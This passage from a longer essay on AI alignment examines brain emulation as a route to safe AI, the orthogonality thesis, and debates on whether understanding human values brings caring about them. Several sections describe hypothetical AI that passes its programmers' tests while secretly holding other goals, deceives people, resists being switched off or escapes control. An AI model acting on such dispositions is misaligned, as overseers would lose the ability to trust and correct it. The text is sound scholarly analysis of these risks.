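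Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, is more hopeful. He expects the first emulations to be more ethical than the average person, because more people would want to upload someone much more ethical than themselves than would want to upload someone much less ethical. Psychologists and psychiatrists could also screen candidates for antisocial tendencies, whereas nobody has comparable experience with machines designed from scratch. Eth accepts that unethical people might still have the means to upload themselves.

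Another weakness of screening is that it can only show how someone behaves while other people can punish them. A candidate who is kind because cruelty has consequences may give the same answers as one who is kind by nature, and have equally good references.

Even an excellent choice gives the machine one person's values, and good people disagree about religion, animals, punishment and much else. Eth suggests a well-coordinated group of emulations from different cultures, who could work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. This is fairer than relying on Maria alone, but the group would still have to settle its disagreements, and someone would have to choose its members.

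### When nobody could catch the liar

Plato imagined a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and asked whether he would have any reason to stay honest. An emulation that became far more capable than everyone around it would be in a similar position. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has an imagined optimist and pessimist debate whether this is a real problem, and says he went back and forth on the question for a long time. Their debate is about a machine with human social drives, but the same arguments apply to a copied person.

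The pessimist starts with Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. He imagines this because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A vastly more intelligent mind could think of lies that nobody could ever detect, and nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, the desire for approval makes people of roughly equal power cooperate, because they can catch and shame one another, but it can't be expected to make a superintelligence treat people well.

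The optimist answers that people take pride in their virtues even when no one is watching. The pessimist agrees that this is true in the short term, but thinks that pride needs occasional real approval and disapproval to last. He argues that people start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others.

The optimist isn't sure that power reliably corrupts people. He thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble despite having a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years. If people do need occasional contact with others who could catch them misbehaving, he says, scientists might find the responsible mechanism and adjust it in a machine. The pessimist doubts that they could.

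The optimist then looks more closely at Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, though he knows it will annoy them. If he mainly feared disapproval, we would expect the opposite. The optimist concludes that Byrnes mainly wants to *be* honest and correct, and dreads failing at that even in private. Byrnes himself concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but that they don't arise automatically.

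The evidence on both sides is thin. Byrnes is describing his own motives, and he has never been in the position the pessimist describes. Lee is a single example, and a disputed one, because his government detained political opponents without trial. A longer list of rulers would be of limited help because rulers are not a random sample of people. If ruthless people are more likely to seize and keep power, rulers will be worse than average even if power doesn't change anyone.

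Builders of an emulation could avoid the selection effect by choosing the person carefully, but they could not avoid any change that power itself causes. Psychologists can separate the two in a laboratory by assigning power at random. But they can give participants only a little power for an afternoon, and the participants have good reason to suspect that someone is watching.

### Speed, copies and edits

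An emulation's life could differ from Maria's in speed as well as power. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, from his book *The Age of Em*, that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, if a colleague took an hour to answer a message, an emulation of Maria would wait about six weeks of her own time. In one calendar year, she would have 1,000 years of experience. No one has lived that long, so nobody knows whether a kind person's values would last.

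A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates a much lower top speed for an emulation, about five times human speed, because thousands of chips would have to exchange signals at every step. At that speed, Maria would gain five years of experience in a year, an amount well within a normal human lifetime. So the danger from speed depends partly on engineering limits that are unrelated to her character.

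Copying can change the values of a population even if every individual stays the same. In the future that Hanson describes, the owners of emulations mostly copy the ones that make the most profit. Suppose a company starts with nine copies of a kind worker and one copy of a ruthless worker. The ruthless copies earn more, so each year the company doubles the number of kind copies and quadruples the number of ruthless ones. After five years it has 288 kind copies and 1,024 ruthless ones, so the ruthless share of the workforce has risen from 10 per cent to 78 per cent.

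The market might favour kind workers instead. Eth reports that Hanson finds at least weak evidence that most emulations would be more trustworthy and law-abiding than people today. But customers value those traits in people who work for them, and a trustworthy employee of a ruthless company can still do a lot of harm.

An emulation could also edit its own mind, perhaps to become more intelligent, and each edit could accidentally change its values. Eth expects emulations to avoid edits that would turn them into people they don't want to be, but they would need to recognise those edits in advance. According to the memo, drugs and small genetic differences already alter people's personalities, and making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change. The edited Maria would be the one judging whether her edit had gone well. An unedited copy of her could check the result, but might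 not understand her more intelligent successor well enough to notice a problem.

### The only known example

These doubts would matter more if anyone had a better candidate than the human brain. Many mammals look after their young and companions, but humans are the only known minds that can do science and also often come to care about strangers.

Byrnes also argues that we should hold a machine with a good disposition to much the same standard of certainty as we hold our children. Even if superintelligent AI were impossible, today's adults would still hand the world over to their children, as every generation has, without knowing what the children would do with it. They should try to bring the children up well, but no one expects them to prove that the children's values will stay fixed forever.

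The comparison is reasonable, but human generations come with protections that an emulation might lack. Young people gain power gradually, they share it with millions of others, and even the worst of them eventually die. Eth partly answers this concern by pointing out that none of the world's seven billion minds of human-level intelligence has managed to take over. He also thinks the brain's messy design would slow an emulation's attempts to improve itself, giving people time to stop a dangerous one. The case for human minds is therefore strongest when there are many emulations with limited power, and weakest when one emulation becomes more powerful than everyone else.

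The memo doubts that even a perfect emulation would be more trustworthy than an ordinary AI. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and they will have put far more effort into designing and testing it. But they can't yet learn everything they would need to know from the model's internals, and Maria's friends have decades of evidence about her. The safer choice depends on how far that evidence applies to an emulation living a life that no human has led.

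### Why a partial copy might be the worst option

An imperfect copy may be more dangerous than a machine that doesn't resemble a brain. Eth reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), considers brain-like AI the least safe of the three routes to AGI. A brain-like system would be messier than one designed from scratch, so engineers would find it harder to give it the values they choose. Unlike an emulation, it also wouldn't inherit a particular person's compassion.

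As Eth describes it, Bostrom at first seems undecided between emulation and AI designed from scratch, but later implies that he would prefer designed AI to come first. He reasons that designed AI will eventually be the most powerful kind, so humanity will have to survive its arrival either way. If emulations come first, humanity has to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one.

Eth replies that emulations could make the second transition safer, because fast, intelligent and carefully chosen emulations would be better than ordinary people at working out how to build a designed AI safely. Suppose, for illustration, that designed AI carries a 40 per cent risk of disaster if ordinary people build it, and that introducing emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. Going straight to designed AI gives a 60 per cent chance of success. Starting with emulations gives a chance of 0.9 × (1 − *r*),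 where *r* is the risk of disaster when emulations build the designed AI. Starting with emulations is therefore safer only if they reduce the risk from designed AI from 40 per cent to below about 33 per cent.

Eth combines the two effects in a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. One line slopes steadily downwards because greater similarity makes a system messier and harder to align. Another stays low and then rises steeply near the end, because a system gets human values only when the copy is almost complete. Together they form a J-shaped curve, in which expected safety falls as a system becomes more brain-like, then rises to its highest point at full emulation.

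The graph illustrates Eth's argument and isn't based on data. Its shape comes from the assumption that values appear only when an AI is very similar to the brain. In an invented example, *x* is similarity to the brain, from 0 to 1. Messiness subtracts 0.5*x*. Values add *x*^10 if they appear only at high similarity, and *x* if they increase in proportion to similarity.

| Similarity (*x*) | Cost of messiness | Values that arrive late | Total if values arrive late | Total if values arrive in step |
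|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.40 | 0.11 | −0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A system that is 80 per cent similar to the human brain is worse than one with no similarity at all if human values appear only late, as similarity nears completion. The J-shaped curve disappears if values arrive in step with the other similarities, because every increase in similarity is then an improvement.

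Some medical evidence favours late arrival. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while small chemical changes can alter how people feel and learn. Common antidepressants, for example, affect emotional processing, and sedatives such as Valium impair memory formation. The memo infers that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its neurons change over time would probably stay coherent but drift away from the original person, like someone on a drug for years, and might even be "effectively drunk or insane". Eth argues that the brain's resilience makes small mistakes in an emulation tolerable, but these cases suggest that abilities are more resilient than character.

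A partial copy can also resemble the brain in some ways and not in others. If Byrnes is right about the brain's two subsystems, developers who copied only the part that learns from scratch would have more than 90 per cent of a brain by volume but none of its innate drives. They would get the drives early if they started with the small remainder instead. The J-curve is plausible if developers first copy whatever makes a system intelligent, as commercial incentives would encourage, but nothing about the brain requires that order.

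Competition could also keep systems near the bottom of the curve. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, described an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human. He asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought it some other advantage. A company that had copied Maria perfectly might then have a reason to make the copy less human.

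### The case against emulation research

If partial copies are dangerous, research that aims at full copies may be dangerous too, because it will produce partial ones first. Some people who fear AI oppose emulation research for this reason. They accept that a true emulation of a good person would be extremely useful and might rescue humanity from other AI, but they object to what researchers would have to discover on the way.

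An emulation needs accurate models of many things, from electrical signals that last milliseconds to changes in gene activity that unfold over days. Some are much harder to study than others, so scientists will understand how parts of the brain work long before they understand all of it. AI companies could use that partial knowledge at once. The opponents therefore think solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would do harm, because it would give developers some of the brain's capability without the person whose values were supposed to make it safe.

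Machine learning makes this worse, in their view. If researchers can't measure how a certain kind of neuron changes over several hours, they could train an artificial network to fill the gap and keep whichever version makes the whole system work best. But a learning rule that works is much easier to find than the one human brains use. The finished system might behave like Maria for 30 seconds and then slowly become someone else as the artificial rules reshaped it. Each gap researchers fill this way makes the system more capable but gives people less reason to trust it.

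The opponents consider several ways around the problem and reject them. Researchers could leave out learning, but a person who can't form new memories or ideas would be about as useful as existing language models. A secret project could try to finish a full copy of the brain before releasing anything, but it would need so many people for so many years that its methods would probably leak. And a team that tried to copy the brain without understanding it would still invent tools that others could use to copy pieces of the cortex.

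This argument is more persuasive about the order in which discoveries are likely to come than about how much they would speed up AI. The opponents concede that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and say this is because neuroscience hasn't yet got far enough. That may be right, but the historical record still doesn't support their prediction. According to Wiley, Koene and the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg concluded in 2019 that emulation might not help AI research very much, since it depends more on the low-level workings of neurons than on the algorithms behind intelligence. The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. This estimate is very rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds for the effect to be large.

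Byrnes agrees with the opponents about projects that aim for a complete human emulation. But he doesn't think everything such a project involves is harmful, and he thinks people should judge research by what it would reveal, not by whether it counts as a partial emulation. His main example is connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He thinks a whole-brain map would reveal little about how the cortex learns that thousands of smaller studies haven't already examined, but could help scientists find the circuits behind compassion. The region that contains those circuits has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. He estimates that researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that pace the work would take centuries.

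The remaining disagreement is about how much risk is worth taking. Byrnes thinks that speeding up AI should count heavily against a proposal, but not rule it out automatically. His opponent answers that researchers and funders have repeatedly accepted a little acceleration in return for progress on safety, and have been bad at judging the trade. Byrnes replies that past misjudgements are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, but not to reject all of them in advance.

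### How far emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as a whole-brain model if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. They count it as an emulation only if it also has an accurate wiring map and meets minimum requirements for several other features, such as cell types. The following table summarises the progress they found.

| Animal | Wiring map | Recording of activity | Computer models |
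|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | About ten complete maps | About half of its neurons at once | Reproduce basic behaviour in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | Scans of the whole brain, with corrections under way | About 80 per cent of the brain | Mostly cover particular circuits, such as eye movement |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Cover the whole brain and predict some responses in feeding and grooming |
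| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of cortex with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons in the cortex | Cover parts of the cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Very small areas, in patients | Test whether computers can run a network of that size |

Even in the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. A wiring map also isn't enough, because it doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the next or how those effects change. Scientists have had one for the worm for nearly four decades and still can't emulate the animal faithfully. According to the 2026 memo, the most advanced model of the worm moves realistically but can't learn, because its connections are fixed. Most other models have the same limitation. A model of Maria with fixed connections might react as she does for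 a few seconds or minutes, but nobody could use it to find out whether her values last.

In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the connections between neurons, attached to a virtual body. The brain model came from a 2024 study, and the company hadn't released the new part, the link between brain and body. Its chief executive claimed 91 per cent behavioural accuracy and said he believed the fly was conscious in a limited way. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that neuroscientists at Montreal and Harvard found the published evidence inadequate for such a claim.

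That September, after the release of the male fly's wiring map, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of these demonstrations didn't connect sensation to movement in a complete loop. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been trained on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Like the model trained on a diary, it produced the right output without working the way it appeared to.

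A human emulation is probably decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Max Schons, a co-author of Zanichelli's, thinks that if emulation works for a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human date could be wrong by 20 to 50 years. According to the 2026 memo, AGI will probably arrive well before then, but even with the help of superintelligent AI, a first human emulation would take at least about a year and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run.

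Schons took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he recalls thinking that AI models might act more in line with human values if researchers could transfer thought and behaviour to them directly from human brains. He is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast, and he sees more promise in emulations as tools for science and medicine.

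## Whether an AI that understands people would care about them

The hope behind the machine's argument is that a machine would become kind simply by learning enough about people, so nobody would need to scan brains or install human drives. Few people, even pessimists, dispute its premise M1, that a capable AI will understand what people value. The dispute is about M2, that whoever understands values is moved by them.

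### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known case against M2 comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Its orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with" almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent.

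By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. The search needs some way to rank plans, but it works the same way whatever the ranking is. A machine that could work out how to cure a disease could use the same skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. It might learn a great deal about people, because they could help it or switch it off, and it would use what it learned about their values to pursue its own goal.

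The thesis has a few exceptions, none of which have to do with kindness. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. *General purpose intelligence*, an online essay that defends the thesis, also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, because an agent with that goal wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs, even beliefs about what would be good, cannot move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

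Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at making plans to satisfy it.

The thesis is only about what is possible, so someone could accept it and still expect 99 out of 100 superintelligent machines to be kind because of how people will build them. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that people move from this modest claim to much bolder ones, such as that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated. The bolder claims need separate evidence about how developers design and train machines. But the modest claim is enough to refute M2, which allows no exceptions,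 because understanding doesn't guarantee care if even one possible machine could understand people and not care about them.

### Whether a clever machine would misread a request

The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested that a powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such scenarios are incoherent because the machine is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it thinks benevolence might involve doing something to people violently against their will. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this plan.

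Loosemore thinks the scenarios depend on a hidden assumption, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, that the machine treats its conclusions as beyond question. It does so even though it knows that its probabilities may be wrong, that its abstract concepts have vague boundaries and that it had to cut its searches short. The scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care when its programmers tell it that the drip must be a mistake. Loosemore predicts that a real machine would notice this contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once, as human minds do.

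He also suggests that programmers add code to check the machine's plans against what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and worried that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore replies that a machine that is supposed to check first would rewire them without asking only if its designers had ranked efficiency above checking, and they could easily rank efficiency lower.

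### Knowing what people meant

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept that the machine would reply that it doesn't care, and they see no contradiction in this. If the machine wrongly believed that the drip causes pleasure, it would have reason to correct its mistake, because otherwise it would fail to produce pleasure. But the mistake might instead be the programmers', who might have given it the goal of maximising pleasure when they wanted something richer. The machine could understand their mistake perfectly and still have no reason to correct it, since doing so would lead to less pleasure. Knowing that its reasoning is fallible wouldn't help, because the reasoning contains no error.

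Suppose the drip would produce 100 units of pleasure and ordinary life would produce 60. Two machines both believe there is a 1 per cent chance that the programmers meant "pleasure at any price". If the programmers meant something else, the drip is worth −100 to them, while ordinary life is worth 60 either way.

| What the machine pursues | Value of the drip | Value of ordinary life | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
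| Pleasure | 100 | 60 | Drip |
| What the programmers meant | 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 100 = −98 | 60 | Ordinary life |

The machines understand the programmers equally well, but this understanding affects the choice only if the machine is trying to do what they meant.

The programmers should therefore build a machine that pursues what they meant. Loosemore's checking code is a version of this idea, and he is right that nothing prevents them from giving it priority. But they have to specify the goal at the beginning, when the system may be too crude to understand the idea of "what we meant", and they can't ask the finished machine how to do it. Telling the machine to become friendly once it is clever enough to understand friendliness has the same problem, because they must first give it some way of recognising friendliness. If they get this slightly wrong, the machine may eventually understand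 exactly what they got wrong and still pursue the wrong goal.

This reply is most persuasive when a machine gets its goal before it understands people. Developers of language models do roughly the reverse. They first train a model on human writing, then shape its behaviour once it has some grasp of what people mean by "honest" or "helpful". This makes the right goal easier to specify, but the developers still have to make the model pursue it.

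### What Loosemore gets right

Kaj Sotala had argued that even an AGI raised with care would probably be unfriendly, and at first he didn't see Loosemore's point. After long discussions with Loosemore, he agreed with an important part of it in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Sotala, 2015). He imagines programmers training an AI on increasingly hard requests, from putting a red block on a green one, to turning off the lights, to writing a sonnet and defending its choice of words. The later tasks require the AI to know a lot about what the programmers have in mind. An AI that could interpret "make people happy" as an order to drug everyone would have ignored so much context that it would have failed much earlier, as in Loosemore's example of a machine that writes a sonnet when asked to move a block.

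Sotala concludes that the drip scenario supports only one of two claims that people often confuse. His Indifference Thesis is that an AI can harm people without hating them, just as builders pave over ants' nests without hating ants. His Difficulty Thesis is that even careful engineers may fail to make an AI care about human values in the right way. Muehlhauser and Helm argued that human values are complex and hard to specify. Sotala thinks their paper supported the Indifference Thesis but not the Difficulty Thesis, because most concepts are complex and hard to specify, and a capable AI has to learn them anyway.

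He had also become less sure of his earlier position. Some learning algorithms trained on fairly simple language tasks had picked up much of the structure of the world as a side effect, so complicated human concepts might not be so hard to learn. He now defended only the weaker claim that human values are harder to learn *and internalise* than most other concepts.

Loosemore's argument doesn't show that an AI would internalise its programmers' values. Their tests show whether the AI can work out what they want and whether it complies while they are watching. An AI with different values might pass because pleasing the programmers serves its own goals. Sotala adds that two minds could learn the same values from the same teachers and later develop them differently because they have different needs. In a reader's example that he discusses, people's enjoyment of meat slows the acceptance of animal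 rights, but an AI doesn't eat. It might start with ordinary human views about cows and soon decide that a cow's life matters as much as a person's. Some people would welcome that conclusion, but the AI's teachers would not have intended it.

### Whether a machine would rethink its goals

Even a machine that started with a bad goal might reject it after thinking it over. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. In the orthogonality thesis, it means skill at reaching a given goal. In predictions that AI will escape human control, it means something like human intelligence but greater, which should include the ability to question goals.

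Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to decide what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that only looked for good moves in the board game Go would be like the foot soldier, and harmless. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so broadly would never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. People reconsider their goals, and a superintelligence is supposed to surpass people at almost everything.

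The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. But it needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better, and while it is deciding, that standard is the goal it already has. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips will compare how many would be made if it kept that goal with how many would be made if it switched to protecting ecosystems, and keeping the goal will usually produce more.

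Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. It offers in return to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as a Swedish mountain. The machine accepts and rewrites its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

He also explains why the Go machine might never conclude that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means winning fewer games, and the killing wouldn't affect the number of wins, then the conclusion is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe it. If "bad" means causing suffering, the machine could see that the killing would be bad, but this wouldn't give it a reason to stop. A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, makes a similar point with suicide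 chess, in which players try to lose. It has nearly the same rules as chess but the opposite goal, so a player can't learn which goal to pursue by studying how the pieces move.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine with a single goal, such as making paperclips, couldn't recognise a worthier goal and adopt it. Häggström replied that if it did, its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard. This reply is consistent and works well for a machine with one clear goal that settles every question, but we can learn little from it about what people will actually build. Häggström attributes human flexibility to confusion about what we want. An AI trained on many overlapping and partly conflicting aims might be confused in the same way, and reflection could then change its goals for better or worse.

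### Working out a vague goal

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that reflection would often improve an AI's goals. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he starts from the fact that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones that would snap if anybody used them. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

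It is puzzling how a machine could learn its final goal, because learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its final goal by reference to some further goal, then that further goal was already the final one. If it uses no standard, it is changing its goal at random. Petersen's solution is coherence, which means making all of one's beliefs and aims, any of which can be revised, fit together. For instance, a goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips has to change.

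He argues that coherence leads to ethics in several steps:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen borrows the example of Hortense, who has the same indifference to future Tuesdays as Parfit's man. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, but knows that she will cancel in horror when the day comes. She might have to hire thugs to drag her there. She is at war with herself.
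2. Software can copy and alter itself, so a machine will find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that continues its project.
3. The machine stands in the same relation to its designers as its descendants do to it. To learn what its goal is, it should therefore consider what they wanted, which was presumably *useful* paperclips. These require paper, and people to use them.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people either. The machine will have to make everybody's goals cohere as well as it can, and Petersen thinks this is close to what ethical reasoning is.

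The third step is the weakest. Someone can know where their aims came from without adopting the aims of whoever gave them. A thief's daughter can understand why her father taught her to pick locks and still become a locksmith. A machine could likewise use its designers' intentions to decide whether staples count as paperclips, then ignore those intentions whenever they conflicted with making more of them. Coherence alone won't prevent this. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

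Petersen also accepts that his argument fails for a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making copies of one exactly described object. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis and far from a guarantee. Four years later, in *Machines learning values* (2020), he still wrote that it was unclear how any intelligent system could learn its final values.

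### Moral judgement and motivation

A more direct defence of M2 comes from motivational internalism, the theory that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. Suppose a man says he ought to visit his sick mother, but feels no inclination to go and no guilt about it. An internalist would say he doesn't mean it, while an externalist would say he may mean it and not care.

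In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines an argument that uses this theory against the orthogonality thesis. The argument has three premises: there are objective moral truths (moral realism); these truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them; and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. The conclusion is that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

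Moral realism and internalism are both respectable views. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. For internalism the figure was 41 per cent, against 45 per cent for externalism. If realism and internalism were held independently, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

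Even if all three premises are true, *some* motivation to act morally may not be enough. An addict who steals his mother's money for heroin may sincerely judge that he shouldn't, but do it anyway because his craving is stronger. A superintelligence might likewise feel a faint reluctance and carry on. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. The moral truth also might not favour humanity. Müller and Cannon remark that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate that position.

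Dung's main objection holds even against the strongest form of internalism. Internalism is a theory about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict that learning enough ethics will give someone a conscience. It allows for a superintelligence that writes excellent papers on ethics, says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can say that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong and was only using the words, which Dung says "is not comforting."

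The objection shows that "understanding values" is ambiguous in the machine's argument. If it means being able to predict what people want and what they will call wrong, M1 is plausible, because a capable AI would find that ability useful. But internalism does not support M2 in this sense. An anthropologist can describe a society's code of honour in detail without feeling any urge to follow it. If "understanding values" means sincerely judging that one ought to act on them, internalism makes M2 true by definition. But then M1 is doubtful, since an AI could become extremely capable without judging this way. The argument works only if both premises use the phrase in the same sense, and neither sense makes both premises plausible.

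### Psychopathy

Externalists often appeal to the amoralist, a person who knows what morality requires but is completely unmoved by it. Dung suggests that psychopaths, whose traits include callousness, shallow emotions and a lack of remorse, might be real examples. If some psychopaths understand right and wrong as well as anybody, M2 is false even for humans.

Reading another person's feelings is different from sharing them. Someone who can tell that a friend is frightened, and why, may not feel any of the fear. The two abilities usually go together, but a torturer relies on reading fear well and would find it hard to work if he shared it.

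Sotala once talked to a person with very strong psychopathic traits, who said they felt no emotional empathy. Until fairly late in life, this person thought people cried and showed anguish as a deliberate strategy for getting sympathy. They learned otherwise only when a partner was crying in their arms and they asked whether the crying was some kind of social game. Yet they said they had long been socially successful and even charismatic. They had assumed everyone else was a bit of a manipulator, and this mistaken assumption had worked well enough.

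This is one person's account of themselves, retold by somebody else, so we can't infer from it what most psychopaths are like. It does illustrate how someone could predict and charm people without feeling anything for them. But this person's understanding was defective, which gives internalists a reply. Someone who thinks that crying is a performance doesn't fully grasp what is wrong with making people cry. Internalists can say the same about psychopaths in general. On their view, a psychopath who calls an act "wrong" may mean only that other people would call it wrong, much as an atheist might call an act a "sin".

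Psychologists can partly test this reply. They could ask psychopaths whether talking in class or hitting another child would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Someone who understands morality should see that permission makes the talking acceptable but not the hitting. If psychopaths couldn't see this, the internalist would have evidence that they lack moral concepts. If they could see it and still didn't care, they would look much more like real amoralists. But correct answers couldn't force the internalist to concede, because on their theory a person without the motive isn't making a moral judgement.

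Neither result would make a similar machine safe. If psychopaths fully understand morality, then understanding doesn't guarantee care. If they don't, then a person can manipulate others with a defective understanding, and a machine might do so too. Sotala's acquaintance eventually worked out that other people's pain was real, and now claims to have a sophisticated intellectual empathy that makes up for the missing emotional kind. Sotala expects a superintelligence to work this out too. By then, though, it might already have other values and use its better understanding to deceive people.

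Evidence about psychopaths could help the machine's argument in another way. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton cites psychopaths' cognitive deficits to suggest that people learn to respond to evidence and to moral considerations through connected abilities. If so, a mind that ignored other people's interests would tend to reason badly about other things too, and a highly capable AI would probably have some moral sensitivity. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out, because Railton's suggestion is about what is likely. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act on it. That is true, but Railton may mean a sensitivity that includes some motivation.

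A bigger problem is that reasoning and sympathy may be connected in human development but not in machines. The same early damage could impair both in a child even if neither depended on the other. A machine would learn differently, and researchers can already train systems to pursue very different rewards with equal skill, as with the agents that keep or share. Dung considers it an open question whether this will remain true of systems that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only certain rewards can produce such systems, intelligence would limit their possible goals, but those goals still might not include caring about people.

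## What language models show about knowing human values and acting on them

Researchers can use language models to test the machine's argument that an AI which understands what people value will act on it. The models learn a great deal about people from human writing. Researchers can then train the same model to behave better or worse and see how much its knowledge of people restrains it.

### Predicting people's choices

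Centaur is a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by converting the records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, into plain text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total. Nature published the work in 2025.

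The researchers tested Centaur first on people whose choices it had not seen, then on new experiments. Each model gives every option a probability. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose, averaged over all choices. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the chosen option a probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64 per cent. The table converts the scores to percentages this way.

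| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

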